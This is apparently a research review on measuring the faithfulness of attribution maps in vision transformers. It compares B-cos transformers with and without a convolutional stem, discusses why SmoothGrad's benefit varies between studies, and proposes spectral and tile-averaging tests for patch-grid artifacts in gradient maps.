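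Comparing faithfulness between networks is difficult. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) argue in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that the usual deletion tests give networks images unlike any they were trained on and don't allow comparisons between models. They designed a protocol to fix both problems and applied it to 23 attribution methods. Attribution quality changed consistently when they varied a network's design, and networks built to be explainable did better than standard ones.

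### B-cos transformers with and without a convolutional stem

B-cos networks are one such design. They replace each linear layer with a transformation that weakens the output when the input points in a different direction from the layer's weights. For a unit-length weight vector w and an input x, the output is

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w · x)

With B = 2, an input at 60 degrees to w has a cosine of 0.5, so the layer halves its ordinary output. If the cosine factors and attention weights are held fixed, the whole network becomes one linear map for each image. The built-in explanation multiplies that map by the image, much as DAVE does before averaging.

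Wróbel and colleagues tested two B-cos vision transformers, one with the usual patch embedding and one with a convolutional stem. The scores below are percentages from the same two tests as before. GridPG uses pictures made from four photographs, and EnergyPG uses single photographs.

| Method | GridPG, no stem | GridPG, stem | EnergyPG, no stem | EnergyPG, stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient | 55.71 | 55.38 | 65.29 | 66.72 |
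| SmoothGrad | 60.27 | 61.30 | 68.16 | 69.59 |
| Built-in explanation | 79.67 | 87.66 | 69.41 | 75.61 |
| DAVE | 84.00 | 88.43 | 78.55 | 79.63 |

The stem raises the built-in explanation's GridPG score by 8 points but makes no real difference to input×gradient. A likely reason is that input×gradient includes the operator variation, which the built-in explanation leaves out. If that part of the derivative is large and erratic, it can hide any improvement from a better first layer. If so, the embedding and the later layers both damage the input×gradient map, and repairing only the embedding doesn't help much.

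The gains from DAVE fit this too, since averaging over shifts should help most when there is a patch grid to remove. DAVE improves on the built-in explanation by 4.33 points without a stem and by 0.77 points with one. The gain with a stem is smaller partly because a score of 87.66 leaves less room for improvement. But DAVE closes 21% of the remaining gap to 100 without the stem and 6% with it, so limited room doesn't fully account for the difference. The gain in EnergyPG is also larger without the stem, at 9.14 points compared with 4.02.

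Wróbel and colleagues also describe the built-in maps as noisier without the stem. One passage in their appendix swaps the names of the two networks, which would reverse the finding, but the network with the stem consistently has the higher scores in the main text.

This evidence comes from only two networks, trained separately, and neither score measures the patch grid. A stem could improve the built-in explanation by helping the network learn better features. B-cos networks are also unusual, since input×gradient scores about 55% on them, compared with 30 to 33% on the four ordinary transformers that Wróbel and colleagues tested. No one appears to have published an experiment that gives an ordinary vision transformer a convolutional stem and measures how its gradient maps change.

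### Why SmoothGrad helps in one study and hardly at all in another

On ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues found that SmoothGrad raised the pointing-game score from 0.65 to 0.85 and the share on the object from 0.30 to 0.40. Across all eight networks, its lead over the plain gradient in the pointing game was one of the few statistically significant differences. In the DAVE paper, by contrast, SmoothGrad's GridPG score on ViT-B was less than two points above that of input×gradient. The different baselines don't explain this discrepancy, because input×gradient and the plain gradient score almost the same in the benchmark.

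GridPG is a harder test because the map has to pick out one object from four, whereas the benchmark only tests whether it separates an object from its background. If SmoothGrad made all four objects in a GridPG picture equally bright, each quarter would still receive 25% of the total.

That can't be the full explanation, because EnergyPG uses single photographs and SmoothGrad barely helps there either. SmoothGrad scores 56.02% on ViT-B, against 55.33% for input×gradient, and about two points lower than input×gradient on DeiT-B. Boxes are coarser than outlines, so they should shrink the gain, but they shouldn't hide it completely. If an object covers 18% of the image, its box covers 59%, and the rest of the map's brightness is spread evenly over the background, then raising the share on the object from 0.30 to 0.40 raises the share in the box from 0.65 to 0.70, a five-point gain that should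 have been visible.

The treatment of signs may matter more. Nishankar and colleagues use absolute values, while Wróbel and colleagues count only positive values. Both choices give the same share on the object when positive and negative values are equally common everywhere. The order of averaging and taking absolute values can also make a difference. Suppose the derivative at a pixel on the object alternates between 4 and −4 across noisy copies, while the derivative at a background pixel stays at 1. The signed averages are 0 and 1, so the background looks brighter. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 4 and 1. The benchmark's formula averages signed gradients, but some software takes absolute values first.

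The amount of noise could also differ between the studies. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes the gradient as a high-pass filter, which strengthens fast variations in the network's output, and SmoothGrad's noise as a low-pass filter, which weakens them. For a function sin(ωx), the derivative has a size of ω, and averaging over noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by

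exp(−ω²σ²/2)

A ripple of 0.01 sin(100x) has a derivative as large as that of sin(x). Averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves 61% of the ripple's derivative, while a standard deviation of 0.03 leaves about 1%. Both barely change the derivative of sin(x). A threefold difference in noise could decide whether SmoothGrad cleans up a map or does very little.

Like the noise averaging in DAVE, this filter does not remove a fixed grid. SmoothGrad still improves scores on ViT-B/16 by a large margin in the benchmark, which is another reason not to read these scores as measures of the grid.

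### Measuring the grid directly

A grid with a 16-pixel period repeats 14 times across a 224-pixel map, so it should be detectable in the map's Fourier spectrum, which splits the map into waves of different widths and directions. No published study appears to have looked for it this way in gradient maps of vision transformers, but a few have done something similar.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) computed spectra for many explanation methods, averaged over 1,000 images, on a ResNet, a vision transformer and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt. They filtered the finest detail out of the gradient, choosing the cut-off for each network and method that maximised a faithfulness score. This raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28 on ResNet-50. The filter helped less on the vision transformer, which they attributed to transformers having no pooling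 or striding. But the patch embedding is a convolution with a stride of 16, so a lack of striding can't be the reason.

The experiments on convolutional networks are a better example to follow. Replacing max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, with average pooling reduced the fine detail in a ResNet-50's gradients. The gradients of an untrained ResNet-50 had much the same spectrum as those of a trained one, so the detail came from the architecture, not from training. A similar swap in a vision transformer, changing only the first layer, would show what the embedding contributes.

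Muzellec and colleagues average the spectrum over all directions at each frequency, which would be a poor way to detect a patch grid. At 14 cycles, the average includes about 88 values, and only four of them come from the grid's horizontal and vertical waves. If those four were ten times as strong as the rest, the average would rise by only about 40%.

A score from another field does take direction into account. *Resolving Representation Ambiguity in Feedforward Novel View Synthesis Transformer via Semantic-Spatial Decoupling* (2026) studies networks that generate new views of a scene, and defines a Grid Artifact Score as

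10 log₁₀(E_axis / E_diag)

where E_axis is the energy of medium and fine detail near the horizontal and vertical directions, and E_diag is the energy in matching diagonal directions. A score of 3 means about twice as much energy along the axes. On 128 synthetic backgrounds, the score rose steadily as the researchers added a stronger grid, and white noise changed it by less than 0.12.

The score was applied to internal features, and it has two weaknesses when used on gradient maps. First, photographs of buildings and horizons also contain many horizontal and vertical edges, which could raise the score without a patch grid. Second, a bright spot in the middle of every patch produces diagonal waves as well as horizontal and vertical ones, so highlighting at patch centres adds to both the numerator and the denominator.

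A more specific measure averages a map's 196 patches into one 16×16 tile, then divides the variance of the tile by the variance of the whole map. The result is the share of the map's variation that depends only on position within the patch. Excluding the map's overall brightness, this equals the share of spectral energy at multiples of 14 cycles in both directions. If the patches have nothing in common, the share should be about 1/196, or 0.5%. A share of 5% would indicate a clear repeated texture. Repeating the calculation with squares of 15 or 17 pixels, which don't match the patch grid, would show what share to expect by chance from a real map.

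Averaging over many images would make the measure more reliable. *Explainable Artifacts for Synthetic Western Blot Source Attribution* (2024) uses a similar idea to identify computer-generated pictures of laboratory tests. It cuts each picture into pieces and averages the noise spectra of the pieces, which makes regular traces of the generating software stand out from the content.

The tile misses flat squares like those Bacha and George often saw, for which the share is zero. To find them, one must also measure the average difference between neighbouring pixels at each of the 16 possible positions relative to the patch border. These averages should be about equal if there is no grid, but if the squares are flat, only the average across the border is above zero.

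The step at the border can also be unusually small. In the earlier four-pixel example, both filters are weak at their edges, so the step at the border is only 0.24, while the steps inside the two patches average 0.36. Testing only for large steps at the border would miss this grid.

The two B-cos transformers would be a good first case for both measurements. If the stem removes the grid, the tile's share should fall to about the chance level and the 16 differences should even out, whether or not the GridPG score changes. Swin-B and PVT-v2 would provide a second comparison, because their first layers have the same spacing, which gives tiles 4 pixels wide, but only PVT-v2's windows overlap.
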